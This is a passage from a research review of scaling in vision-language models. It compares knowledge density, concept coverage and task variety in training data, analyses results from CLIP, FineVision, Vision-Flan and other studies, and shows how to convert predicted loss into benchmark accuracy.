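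The "captions only" mixture also kept the 15 percent of other data, which includes reading text, locating objects and operating software from screenshots. The models had probably learned to answer questions before this training began, because the baseline almost certainly started from a trained language model. It scored 70 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, which a model of this size could hardly do after training from scratch on 40 billion tokens of text.

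Other experiments suggest that specialised tasks can be a small part of pretraining. *Molmo2* (2026) compares a model pretrained on captions, text and examples of pointing at objects with one pretrained on captions and text alone. The second model saw more pointing data during fine-tuning to make up for the omission, and then scored 0.8 points lower on questions about images and 1.2 points lower on pointing. Tong and colleagues found that 20 billion VQA tokens combined with 80 billion tokens of general data gave higher accuracy on visual questions than 100 billion VQA tokens did, whether the general data was video, image-text pairs or plain text. Both results fit the view that more of the same task data soon stops helping, but every model still trained on some task data before testing.

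ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) also provides contrary evidence for text in images. It describes generating questions about documents, charts and tables from transcriptions and the images themselves. Adding these questions to pretraining "significantly improved" the model's understanding of such text, although the report gives no figures for the effect. A transcription lists every number in a table, but it doesn't give the model practice at finding the right row and column and working out an answer, which a question may require.

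### Captions for pairs of images

In their second experiment, Zou and colleagues tried to raise knowledge density. A multimodal model described the category, main objects and distinguishing details of each image. The researchers then paired images that belonged to the same broad category but differed in detail, and a model discarded any pair whose relationship it could not explain simply to a young child. For each remaining pair, they prompted a model to write a single caption that described and compared both images. For a separate interleaved variant, a model wrote one long description of three or more related images.

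These models had the same architecture as before and were trained on about 50 billion tokens. In one variant, pair captions replaced both the captions and the VQA data, and in another, only the captions. The table gives the results for both.

| Training run | Tokens | VQA data | Nine visual benchmarks | MMBench alone | In-house visual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100B | Original | 60.2 | 75.1 | 40.3 |
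| Captions only | 100B | None | 59.7 | 70.0 | 40.4 |
| Questions rebuilt from captions | 100B | Rebuilt | 60.5 | 73.7 | 38.9 |
| Baseline | 50B | Original | 59.3 | 72.4 | 39.7 |
| Pair captions, no VQA | 50B | None | 59.2 | 69.7 | 41.6 |
| Interleaved descriptions, no VQA | 50B | None | 57.2 | 66.9 | 37.8 |
| Pair captions with VQA | 50B | Original | 60.2 | 72.3 | 44.0 |

The best variant gained 1 point on the public benchmarks, about as much as the baseline gained from doubling its tokens. At face value, pair captions helped as much as another 50 billion tokens of ordinary data. That would be useful to a developer, but it does not show that density matters more than token count, because raising either one helped by about the same amount.

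Two-thirds of the total improvement also comes from one small test, MM-Vet, which has open-ended questions requiring several skills. The score on MM-Vet rose by 5.8 points, equivalent to about 13 of its 218 questions. The average gain over the other eight benchmarks is 0.4 points. Zou and colleagues do not report repeated runs that would show how much such averages vary by chance.

Keeping the VQA data mattered as much as adding pair captions. With pair captions but no VQA data, the average was slightly below the baseline, and restoring the VQA data raised it by 1.1 points. The MMBench scores show the same pattern in both experiments. The three variants without questions lost between 2.7 and 5.5 points, while the two with questions lost at most 1.3. This result fits poorly with the claim in the paper's title that task format does not drive scaling.

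On the in-house tests, the best variant gained more, 4.3 points on average. Almost all of that gain came from four tests of screen understanding and of locating text or objects. The object recognition score fell in all three new variants, although knowledge of more objects is the first benefit one might expect from denser data. The screen results also weaken the explanation suggested earlier for the loss with rebuilt questions, because the pair-caption prompt also excludes menus and navigation bars, yet the screen scores rose.

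These tests seem unstable. The baseline scored 74.7 on information extraction after 50 billion tokens but 42.9 after 100 billion. More training of the same kind should not cause such a large drop, so the test or its scoring may have changed between the experiments. Comparisons within one experiment are safer, but a difference of a few points on a single in-house test is weak evidence.

The interleaved variant was meant to add knowledge by connecting several images, but its visual average was 2.1 points below the baseline. Zou and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of many images match words to pictures less precisely. They did not report the density of this data, so either density alone was not enough or the method failed to produce the dense data the experiment was meant to test.

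All three variants did better than the baseline on text benchmarks. The best gained an average of 3.2 points over three tests, with about 70 percent of the gain coming from GPQA-Diamond. The interleaved variant, the worst on images, gained 2.5 points. Wu and colleagues found that blanking the images made no difference to plain-text loss, which suggests that the long descriptions may have helped simply as additional prose.

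### What the density count measures

Samples with pair captions contained an average of 32 knowledge elements, 45 percent more than the 22 in ordinary caption and VQA samples. But each pair-caption sample has two images, so the average per image was 16 elements, down from 22.

Whether density rose per token, the unit in which Zou and colleagues fixed their training budget, depends on the length of the captions. Suppose an image takes $i$ tokens and a caption takes $c$. Zou and colleagues report that many pair captions have about as many tokens as single-image captions. In that case, pairs are denser per token if

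$$\frac{32}{2i+c} > \frac{22}{i+c}, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad c > 1.2\,i$$

A 64-token image needs a caption of at least 77 tokens, which is easy to write. A large image in Qwen3-VL takes 784 tokens and needs a caption of over 940. If the pair caption is twice as long as a single caption, pairs have 27 percent fewer elements per token, regardless of image size. In the example that Zou and colleagues print, the pair caption is more than twice as long as the two single captions combined.

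The same example shows a problem with counting elements equally. The original caption of one image is a news headline that names the actress Kim Go-eun and the film *Canola*. The pair caption calls the people in this image "a young woman and an older woman" and describes washing on a line, stone walls and a sense of warmth. The pair caption lists more elements, but the names in the original were the only part a model could not have worked out from the image. The extraction prompt covers moods and impressions as well as facts, so the count can rise without any gain in knowledge about the world.

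Zou and colleagues call the count an approximate proxy that relies on a language model's judgment. They consider density probably necessary but not sufficient for scaling, since reasoning and abstraction may need other changes, and they leave a formal theory to future work. But their claim that density governs scaling goes beyond their data, because they measured density for two training sets and used one model size. Establishing a scaling law for density would require training models of several sizes at several densities, to test whether performance follows a curve and whether that curve holds for a model not used to fit it.

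The thesis also moves between knowledge density and knowledge coverage, the number of distinct concepts and facts in the whole corpus. For a corpus $X$, the two quantities are

$$\text{average density} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} |K(x)|, \qquad \text{coverage} = \Big|\bigcup_{x \in X} K(x)\Big|$$

A million detailed captions of dogs on grass have high density but low coverage, while a million photographs of different species, each labelled only with its name, have low density but high coverage. A text corpus that grows from 7 to 36 trillion tokens gains mainly coverage, because the new documents describe things that earlier ones did not. Pairing images that are already in a corpus adds comparisons between them, but no new objects. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about coverage, the quantity that would make multimodal scaling resemble text scaling.

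### How often a concept appears

Most of the evidence on coverage comes from CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions and can then label a picture by choosing the closest of several class names. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) took 4,029 concepts from 27 tests and counted how often each appeared in five training sets of 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs. They counted a pair only if both the caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging model detected it in the picture.

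Accuracy on a concept rose in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency $f$:

$$\text{accuracy} = a + b\,\log_{10} f$$

Each further gain of $b$ points takes ten times as many examples. If a concept has 10,000 pairs, the next gain requires 100,000 and the one after that a million. All the CLIP models in the study showed this pattern, and the quality of pictures from 24 image-generating models followed similar trends.

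Common concepts might be easier to recognise, or web data might contain near-copies of the test images that depict them. Udandarao and colleagues took a training set of 200 million samples and removed the 50 million most similar to the test data. Accuracy fell, but the logarithmic trend remained, and it also held for models trained on 30 million synthetic pairs with a deliberately different distribution of concepts. These controls do not rule out every difference in difficulty, but such differences are unlikely to explain the whole trend.

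More than two-thirds of the concepts were very rare relative to the size of the training sets, and mostly the same concepts were rare in every set. A larger web crawl therefore adds examples of every concept but does little to correct the imbalance between them. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports the same link between frequency and accuracy in two other analyses of web data, covering 400 million and 2 billion pairs. It also describes other researchers' attempt to collect equal numbers of images for 500,000 search phrases, more than half of which returned fewer than 50 samples.

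If the logarithmic rule holds, developers can improve average accuracy a lot by changing how often each concept appears in the training data. Suppose one concept has a million examples and another has 100. Replacing 900 examples of the first with 900 of the second raises accuracy on the rare concept by $b$ points and lowers it on the common one by only $0.0004\,b$. For a fixed total number of examples, average accuracy over concepts is highest when all are equally frequent.

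Experiments that change the balance of concepts in the training data partly support this. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that shows rare concepts to a CLIP-style model more often. On rare classes, the resulting model beat one trained on twice as many samples, with negligible loss on common classes. ByteDance Seed ran a test on photographs of 366,600 species, using versions of a vision-language model with 1.1 billion active parameters, each trained on 12 billion tokens.

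| Training images | Limit per species | Passes | Accuracy on common species | Accuracy on rare species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 million | None, random selection | 1 | 78.9% | 10.5% |
| 46 million | 1,000 | 1 | 79.2% | 44.9% |
| 15 million | 100 | 3 | 60.3% | 89.4% |

This comparison separates the effect of coverage from those of density and token count better than the experiments with pair captions. All three versions use the same source of data and the same number of tokens, yet accuracy on rare species differs by a factor of more than eight. The limit of 1,000 did not lower accuracy on common species, but the limit of 100 lowered it by 19 points, so a developer can set the limit too low. That version has the highest average over the two tests, but someone who mostly photographs common species would get worse results with it.

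The species results are also roughly consistent with a logarithmic rule. The random selection contains about 28 percent of the full collection. If the limits kept every image of the rare species, the model saw each of these species about 3.5 times as often in the second version as in the first, and another 3 times as often in the third. These increases added 34 and 45 points. The 45-point gain came entirely from showing the model the same images three times, which under Khandelwal and colleagues' law is equivalent to only 1.9 passes over new images. Their law describes average loss, and repetition may help much more for a species with a few dozen photographs. The two accuracy columns should not be compared because the tests differ in difficulty. In the last row, the model did better on rare species without having seen more images of them.

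Developers already rebalance training data toward rarer subjects. ByteDance Seed had an earlier model label the subject of each web image, then duplicated the text for subjects that appeared less than half as often as average. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) describes matching each image to its nearest concepts and sampling it in inverse proportion to their frequency, which produced a balanced set of 85 million images. Neither method changes how much information a single caption contains.

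Coverage of single concepts may not be enough when a familiar object appears next to an unexpected one. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how much more often two words occur together in the training captions than chance would predict from their separate frequencies. CLIP's accuracy on natural photographs edited to contain pairs of objects had a correlation of 0.75 with this measure. The 4,029 concepts in Udandarao and colleagues' list form 8.1 million possible pairs, so no realistic corpus could show all of them often. Pair captions that compare related images might help, but Zou and colleagues did not test unusual combinations.

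### From 10 billion pairs to 100 billion

A logarithmic rule has to level off somewhere, because accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, studied the largest scale so far reported. They collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, with no filter for quality or language, and drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion. They trained image-text matching models on each set until every model had processed 100 billion pairs, so the model with 10 billion pairs was trained on each pair ten times. Compute, token count, average density and the proportions of different concepts were about the same across the sets, so only the number of distinct examples changed.

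Training on ten times as many distinct pairs made no significant difference on common benchmarks such as ImageNet and COCO ($p = 0.9$). The largest model's accuracy rose from 74.4 to 75.1 percent on ImageNet and fell from 58.0 to 57.5 percent in finding the right COCO caption for a photograph. Scores on tests of cultural diversity did improve ($p = 0.002$). For example, a medium-sized model's accuracy in identifying which country a household photograph came from rose from 35.9 to 41.7 percent.

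The cultural gains were uneven. In the largest model, accuracy in locating photographs rose by 2.6 to 5.4 points on three tests. Recognition accuracy rose by 1.2 points for household objects from around the world, 0.1 points for everyday objects from several regions, and 1.3 points for landmarks. The additional data mostly helped the model identify where a picture was taken, and did much less to help it recognise what was in the picture.

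Rare languages gained more than common ones from the larger dataset when the models had to match images with captions. Telugu makes up 0.036 percent of the data, or 3.6 million pairs in the smaller dataset and 36 million in the larger. Maori makes up 0.001 percent, or about 100,000 and 1 million pairs. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues obtained a similar benefit without collecting more data, by raising seven rare languages to 1 percent of the data each. Accuracy rose markedly in these languages and fell slightly in common ones.

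Quality filtering had the opposite effect. Keeping only the 5 billion pairs in which image and English text matched best raised scores on common benchmarks but lowered them on cultural ones. The filter favours content its own model already recognises, so filtering can make a corpus cleaner while reducing what it covers. This makes it harder to measure knowledge by how good individual samples look.

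These results suggest that repeated examples are nearly as good as new ones for concepts that a corpus already covers well, while rare concepts still benefit from variety. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) reports a similar flattening with a vision encoder that learns by predicting captions. The encoder's scores on visual questions and captioning rose steeply between 1 and 4 billion training samples and only slightly between 4 and 8 billion. The training set has roughly a billion images, so most of those samples were repeats. Such a curve may flatten because the encoder has run out of new images, in which case adding more could still improve its scores.

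High scores are not the main reason for the saturation that Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found. Across languages, they found only a weak relation between starting scores and gains, and a score of 58 percent on COCO leaves much room for improvement. The remaining errors may depend more on fine detail, ambiguous captions or model size, as the largest model had roughly 600 million parameters.

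Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested whether the wider coverage carries over to vision-language models. They connected their medium-sized encoders to PaliGemma, a small vision-language model, and trained it on 50 million examples before fine-tuning it for each test. With the encoder frozen, average scores were 73.6, 72.7 and 73.9 for encoders trained on 1, 10 and 100 billion distinct pairs. Even the multilingual tests showed no consistent gain. These averages alone would give a developer little reason to collect the larger dataset, but the later training may have been too short to use the additional knowledge, or the tests may rarely have required it.

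### Rare facts and larger models

Text models depend on frequency too. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked language models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the titles, authors and other details were correct. For 16 dense models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted the quality of the references, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

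$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

$P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are unrelated to the exponents in the loss laws. The formula accounts for 60 percent of the variation across four families of models, and for 74 to 94 percent within single families.

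The curve is nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle, where quality is about 0.5. More data on a topic therefore helps little if the model knows almost nothing about it or already knows it well. In between, the relation is close to the straight line that Udandarao and colleagues found for images. The number of published works only roughly indicates how often a topic appears in the training text, and a topic with more publications also has more facts to learn. Even so, the similarity suggests that multimodal and text scaling may differ less in principle than Zou and colleagues propose, since in both cases what a model knows about a subject depends on how often the subject occurs in its data.

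Model size can partly make up for rarity. On the steep part of the curve, ten times as many parameters raised the quality of references by about 0.22 in the Llama family. Ten times as many publications on a topic raised it by about 0.08 across all four families. Udandarao and colleagues saw signs of the same effect in images. They built a test from the 290 rarest concepts in their training sets, such as the worm snake and the tropical kingbird, and found that 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. But among the larger models, each additional point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 more points on the rare concepts. A larger model may recognize a rare bird better even if developers can't find more pictures of it, provided that the training data already includes some.

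## Variety of tasks in the training data

A model that can recognise a rare bird may be unable to count the birds in a photograph or say which one is on the left. One view is therefore that progress depends on supervision variety, the number of different tasks and question formats in the training data. Zou and colleagues dispute this for pretraining, because average scores barely changed when they replaced visual questions with captions. The case for variety comes mainly from instruction tuning, a later and much shorter stage in which developers train a model on instructions paired with the desired outputs.

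### What many tasks can teach

If every training example asks for a caption of a photograph, the model can reach a low loss while ignoring the instruction. If the same photographs also come with requests to count the dogs or read a sign, the correct output depends on the request, so the model has to use it. With enough different requests, the model may learn to follow instructions it has never seen.

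Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, isolated this effect with a task that requires no knowledge of the world. They gave small language models a string of letters and a rule to apply to it, such as replacing "ab" with "q". Each model trained on a million examples, but the number of rules varied. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, despite seeing thousands of examples of each. Models trained on 1,000 or more always did. The change came abruptly at around 400. The kind of rule mattered too. Models trained on one type of highly patterned string, such as "aaabbbccc", failed on less patterned ones, while models trained on three types of pattern succeeded if they had seen enough rules.

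Visual questions can also train a model on details that captions omit, such as counts, positions and small print. A caption spreads the loss over many words, some of them predictable from language alone, while a question about how many dogs there are puts the loss on one word that depends on the picture. But adding the number of dogs to the caption would also raise its knowledge density, so the only benefit clearly due to task variety is learning to follow new instructions.

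### From text instructions to visual tasks

In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected 1,616 text tasks with written instructions. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on up to 757 of them and tested it on 119 others, excluding training tasks that shared a source dataset with a test task. Its score, based on word overlap with reference answers, rose by about the same amount each time the number of tasks doubled. Using more than 64 examples per task did not help, so fewer than 50,000 examples were enough for all 757 tasks. Since the extra examples also contained new text, this suggests that the gains from more tasks did not come only from training on more text, although text from the same dataset tends to be similar.

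Training on more tasks could partly make up for a smaller model. A model with about 770 million parameters scored 48.0 after training on all 757 tasks, nearly matching the 48.4 that the 3-billion-parameter model scored after training on 128. If scores rise with the logarithm of both the number of tasks and the number of parameters, as the results suggest, doubling the tasks is worth roughly 70 percent more parameters.

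Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, trained models of five sizes on between 8 and more than 1,800 text tasks. On tasks included in every training run, scores peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though less in larger models. On MMLU, which none of the runs included, scores rose with the logarithm of the number of tasks, and only the smallest model peaked before the full set. When gains flatten therefore depends on whether the test uses tasks the model was trained on or new ones. Longpre and colleagues also warn that counting tasks treats them all as equally useful, and that adding more tasks from one source may eventually stop helping.

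"The Flan Collection" includes tasks made by swapping inputs and outputs, such as writing a question that fits a given answer. Leaving out these inverted tasks lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 50.3 to 41.7, but its average on tasks included in training stayed at 73.8. Swapping adds tasks without adding facts, so this is good evidence that variety itself can help. The size of the effect is less certain, because removing any of three other parts of the training method also lowered the MMLU score by 3 to 5 points.

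Xu, Feng and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to images in *Vision-Flan*. They assembled 187 tasks from academic datasets, including reading text, identifying aircraft and answering questions about radiology scans, and used them to fine-tune a vision-language model built on a 13-billion-parameter language model. Scores rose as they added tasks and were highest with all 187. Because adding tasks also added examples, they ran further comparisons that held the total number of examples roughly constant.

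| Training examples | Tasks | Examples per task | MMBench | MME | POPE | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 45.0 | 936 | 51.9 | – |
| 100,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 58.3 | 724 | 81.0 | 32.6 |
| 100,000 | 187 | 500 | 58.8 | 1,314 | 83.3 | 33.3 |
| 200,000 | 20 | 10,000 | 58.8 | 897 | 83.4 | 31.8 |
| 200,000 | 187 | 1,000 | 63.5 | 1,374 | 83.6 | 33.7 |
| 1.66 million | 187 | Up to 10,000 | 69.8 | 1,538 | 85.9 | 34.4 |

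The large effect is on MME, a set of yes-or-no questions about images. Random guessing would score about 750 out of 2,000, so the model trained on ten tasks did no better than chance, and worse than before fine-tuning. The yes-or-no format alone does not explain this, because POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture, uses the same format. MME also covers landmarks, paintings and celebrities, and the ten tasks may have included few such images. The improvement with 187 tasks could therefore come from training on more subjects.

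On the other three tests, adding tasks while keeping the number of examples fixed raised scores by 0.2 to 2.3 points, except for a 4.7-point gain on MMBench with 200,000 examples. Increasing the examples from 200,000 to 1.66 million with the same 187 tasks added another 6.3 points. The text model gained nothing from more than 64 examples per task, but the vision-language model was still improving at well over 1,000, possibly because the text model had already learned the language used in its tasks while the vision-language model was still learning to interpret images.

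*Personalized Vision via Visual In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a similar difference between familiar and new tasks. The experiments used models that carry out visual tasks, such as outlining an object, and fixed the total number of training images at values from 10 to 200. Dividing these images among many tasks with few examples each led to better performance on new tasks than dividing them among a few tasks with many examples each. However, adding tasks lowered performance on the tasks seen in training.

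### Open datasets in which everything grows

Larger open datasets make the effects of tasks, images and facts harder to separate. In *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) combined more than 200 public sources into a collection of 24 million samples in nine categories, including charts, mathematics, counting and reading text. They trained a 460-million-parameter model on this collection and on three earlier ones, for the same number of steps, and averaged its accuracy over 11 benchmarks.

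| Dataset | Images | Answer tokens | Participation ratio | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 2.5M | 1.0B | 87 | 35.9 |
| The Cauldron | 2.0M | 0.3B | 129 | 38.9 |
| Cambrian-7M | 5.4M | 0.8B | 153 | 44.6 |
| FineVision | 17.3M | 9.5B | 183 | 49.6 |

The participation ratio measures how evenly the images cover different kinds of content. An encoder turns each image into a vector, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of these vectors along direction $i$:

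$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The ratio is $n$ if the variance is spread equally over $n$ directions, and 1 if it all lies in one direction. Ranking the four datasets by this ratio gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, but ranking them by number of images does not. Four datasets are too few to establish the relation. Even if it held, it would be as much evidence that coverage matters as that varied tasks do, because the ratio describes the images.

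Test images that leaked into the training data do not explain FineVision's lead. When the researchers removed overlapping images, the model trained on FineVision lost 1.6 points, while those trained on the other datasets lost 2.7 to 3.7. Keeping only the samples that another model rated highly generally did not help. The researchers favour preserving breadth over aggressive filtering, but acknowledge that their ratings may have been a poor basis for choosing data.

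Adding a task to the training data can greatly improve a model's performance on that task. FineVision includes screenshots paired with actions such as clicking a button, and the model trained on it scored 20 percent on ScreenSpot-V2, a test of locating items on a screen. Two SmolVLM2 models, one of the same size and design and one about four times as large, scored zero. After each model trained for one pass on a set of screenshot tasks, the SmolVLM2 models reached 24 and 41 percent, and the FineVision model reached 48. The FineVision model had already been trained on those tasks, so part of its lead came from the extra training.

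The number of datasets is also a weak measure of variety. *More with Less* (2026), a study of vision-language models for satellite and aerial images, calls the number of sources "only a coarse proxy for data diversity" and adds that some subjects may improve more simply because they have more room to improve.

### More questions of the same kind

Tong and colleagues found that a model trained on 20 billion VQA tokens and 80 billion tokens of general data outperformed one trained on 100 billion VQA tokens. This is evidence against adding ever more of one kind of task data. It provides little evidence about adding new kinds, because none of the models used the other 80 billion tokens for a wide range of new visual tasks. Every model also trained for one pass on Cambrian-7M, which contains many tasks, before testing, so the experiment could not show how a model would perform without varied supervision.

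Repetition may also have held back the VQA-only model. Tong and colleagues represent each image with 256 tokens. At that rate, the images and answers in FineVision, which its developers described in 2025 as the largest open collection of its kind, come to about 14 billion tokens. With the questions included, 100 billion tokens would be roughly six passes over a collection of that size. Under the law that Khandelwal and colleagues fitted to image data, six passes over the same data help only about as much as one pass over twice as much data. Unless Tong and colleagues had a much larger source of questions, repetition may partly explain their result, since repeated data loses value in any format.

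### Mixing tasks in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, receives a reward that depends on its answer, and becomes more likely to produce answers that earn high rewards. Developers use it after pretraining to improve reasoning. *Vero* (2026) presents an open method for training vision-language models this way on a mixture of visual tasks, and concludes that covering a wide range of tasks matters at least as much as using a sophisticated algorithm. Most of its analyses use models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the relative importance of the two could differ in larger models.

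Science and mathematics problems encouraged long answers in which the model checked its work and backtracked, while locating objects and searching an image favoured short, direct answers. A model trained only on mathematics might therefore learn habits that are unhelpful for finding a small object. As well as teaching more instructions, a mixture of tasks can teach a model to choose an approach that suits the problem.

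*Vero* compares the effects of task breadth and of the algorithm, but does not separate the effect of breadth from that of new knowledge. New facts are less likely to explain the gains under reinforcement learning, however, because a reward that marks an answer right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, far less than a detailed caption. The gains more likely come from better use of the model's existing knowledge, although new tasks also bring new images that can train its perception.

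### An experiment to separate tasks from knowledge

A set of radiology questions adds a new task to a training mixture, along with thousands of scans and many medical facts. If scores improve, any of these could be the cause. A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of several levels of each factor, could separate their effects.

Researchers could start with images whose annotations list the objects, their positions and number, and any visible text. To vary knowledge, they would select images covering 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 concepts, keeping the number of images the same. To vary tasks, they would turn the same annotations into 1, 10 or 100 kinds of task. The single-task version would use captions that state every annotated fact, so that additional tasks would add no information. Xu and colleagues have shown that deriving tasks this way is practical, for example by turning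 object-detection labels into questions about which object on a list appears in the image.

Every model would train on the same number of tokens, with the same amount of repetition. The tests would include familiar and new concepts, each with familiar and new tasks. For $K$ concepts and $T$ tasks, a simple description of the scores at one model size would be

$$\text{score} = s + k\log K + t\log T + m\log K\log T$$

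When $K$ and $T$ are measured relative to a baseline mixture, $k$ measures the benefit of broader knowledge and $t$ the benefit of more tasks. A positive $m$ would mean that each makes the other more useful, as one would expect if practice with tasks teaches a model to apply its knowledge. Repeating the experiment at several model sizes would show whether any of these benefits shrinks as models grow. This matters for forecasts because the text results suggest that more tasks can partly substitute for more parameters.

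*More with Less* gives cost as a reason for not running more controlled comparisons, but a large laboratory could afford a modest version. Testing every combination of three levels of knowledge, three levels of task variety, three model sizes (0.5, 1 and 2 billion parameters) and three random seeds would take 81 runs. At 20 billion tokens each, the runs would use about $1.1 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs in total, less than half the largest training budget in the encoder experiments of Brown and colleagues.

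No published vision-language study appears to have run the full experiment. ByteDance Seed's species comparison varied the balance of concepts within one task, while Zou and colleagues changed the format of largely the same content. *Concepts or Skills?* (2025) offers a way to measure both factors in existing data. Its method finds training examples that resemble a target either in what the image shows or in the skill the instruction requires, based on the hypothesis that the most useful examples differ by task.

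A closer model for the design is *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026), which describes training 30 small networks on up to 16 mathematical tasks and testing transfer to four others, including finding the number before a given one. Nine more networks serve as controls. Some train without the tasks most closely related to the test tasks, such as finding the next number. Others train on 16 tasks for twice as long, so that each task gets as much practice as in the eight-task version. A vision experiment would need similar controls, because a new training task can improve transfer simply because it resembles the test, and adding tasks can reduce transfer by leaving less practice for each.

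### Whether variety matters more in later stages

Pretraining may supply most of a model's knowledge, while varied tasks matter more afterwards, when the model learns to use it. This would reconcile the evidence, and it fits the contrast between Longpre and colleagues and Zou and colleagues. When Longpre and colleagues left out tasks built from existing text, their model's MMLU score fell by 8.6 points. Zou and colleagues added questions built from existing captions, which raised their model's visual average by only 0.8 points and its MMBench score by 3.7. Longpre and colleagues started with a model trained only to continue text, whereas Zou and colleagues' model could probably already answer questions. Once a model has learned to follow varied instructions, more task formats may add little.

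Broad knowledge also takes a lot of data to add late, because of the logarithmic rule for concepts, but a model can learn how to respond from much less. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 1,000 conversational examples written by GPT-4, and its score on LLaVA-Bench, which tests whether answers suit human preferences, rose from 38.5 to 78.3. Using more examples lowered the score. Much of the gain was in style, because the academic tasks had taught the model to give very short answers.

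Tong and colleagues found something similar when a model had to predict what a robot's camera would see after a movement. They trained models on 200 billion tokens and varied the share of navigation data from 0.1 to 25 percent. Performance levelled off at about 1 percent, or 2 billion tokens. The models seem to have gained most of the ability from the rest of the training data, including ordinary video, and to have needed only a small amount of navigation data to learn the specific task.

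Perception fits the division less well. Xu and colleagues froze the vision encoder during fine-tuning. Training only the language model achieved nearly the full gain on MMBench, with a score of 69.2 against 69.8 when they also trained the layers connecting it to the encoder. Their tasks mainly taught the language model to use information the encoder already supplied. If an encoder discards small print, training the language model on more reading tasks cannot recover it. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work that attributed the poor reading ability of LLaVA, an early vision-language model, to a lack of text-detection examples in pretraining.

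Other results suggest that early variety helps somewhat. In the Molmo2 experiments, adding more pointing data during fine-tuning did not fully make up for leaving pointing data out of pretraining. Tong and colleagues compared mixtures with the same number of tokens and got the best answers to visual questions by combining text, video, captioned images and video with actions. That mixture also had more varied content, so the result has the same confound as the larger datasets.

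The usual experiments may exaggerate the division. Pretraining studies often give every model the same varied fine-tuning before testing, which can hide a benefit from early variety. Fine-tuning studies start from models that already contain a lot of knowledge and add relatively little data, so they are unlikely to detect the value of broader knowledge. A direct test would vary tasks and knowledge separately in each stage, then check whether late training can make up for what pretraining left out.

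## From lower loss to better results on vision-language tests

To forecast a test score from a scaling law, researchers usually take two steps. They extrapolate loss from small training runs to a larger compute budget $C$, then convert that loss into accuracy with a curve fitted to existing models:

$$L(C) = E + \frac{K}{C^{\gamma}}, \qquad P(L) = c + \frac{u-c}{1+e^{k(L-L_0)}}$$

In the first formula, $E$ is the irreducible loss, and $K$ and $\gamma$ are fitted constants. In the second, $P$ is accuracy, $c$ is the score from guessing, and $u$ is the highest score that models can reach. $L_0$ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between $c$ and $u$, and $k$ sets how steeply accuracy rises. Over a narrow range, a straight line can approximate this S-shaped curve.

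The second step is necessary because average loss can change little even when predictions of the few words that depend on the picture change a lot. Suppose one word in a hundred can be predicted only by reading a sign. If the loss on those words falls from 3 to 1, the typical probability of the correct word rises from 5 to 37 percent. The average loss falls by only 0.02, about as much as Chinchilla's would fall with twice the training text.

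### A worked example with charts

ByteDance Seed reduced this problem by tracking loss separately for different categories of training data. During the main stage of Seed1.5-VL's multimodal training, when the model's size was fixed, most of these losses followed a power law in the number of tokens $D$. For data on recognising text in images, the fit was

$$\log L \approx -0.1817 \log D - 0.7011$$

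Ten times as many tokens therefore cut this loss by 34 percent. For data on locating objects, the exponent was 0.0785, which means a cut of only 17 percent. The researchers then related the text-recognition loss to accuracy on two tests, ChartQA and InfographicVQA, which ask about charts and infographics:

$$P_{\text{ChartQA}} \approx 0.7139 - 0.0968 \log L, \qquad P_{\text{Infographic}} \approx 0.5319 - 0.1488 \log L$$

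The equations don't specify the base of the logarithm. If the logarithm is natural, ten times as many tokens raise accuracy by 4.1 points on ChartQA and 6.2 on InfographicVQA. If it is base 10, the gains are 1.8 and 2.7 points.

Suppose the first step was too optimistic, and the loss after this increase in tokens is 10 percent higher than predicted. With natural logarithms, ChartQA accuracy is then 0.9 points lower than predicted, a shortfall equal to 23 percent of the predicted gain. The percentage is the same for InfographicVQA and for either base, because accuracy is linear in $\log L$, so the slope and the base cancel when the shortfall is divided by the gain.

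An S-shaped curve can shrink or enlarge an error in predicted loss. The table uses an invented four-choice test with $c = 25$ percent, $u = 95$ percent, $L_0 = 2$ and $k = 20$. It shows the effect of underestimating loss by 0.06, about the size of Khandelwal and colleagues' error in predicting text loss.

| Predicted loss | Actual loss | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.30 | 2.36 | 25.2% | 25.1% |
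| 2.00 | 2.06 | 60.0% | 41.2% |
| 1.80 | 1.86 | 93.7% | 91.0% |

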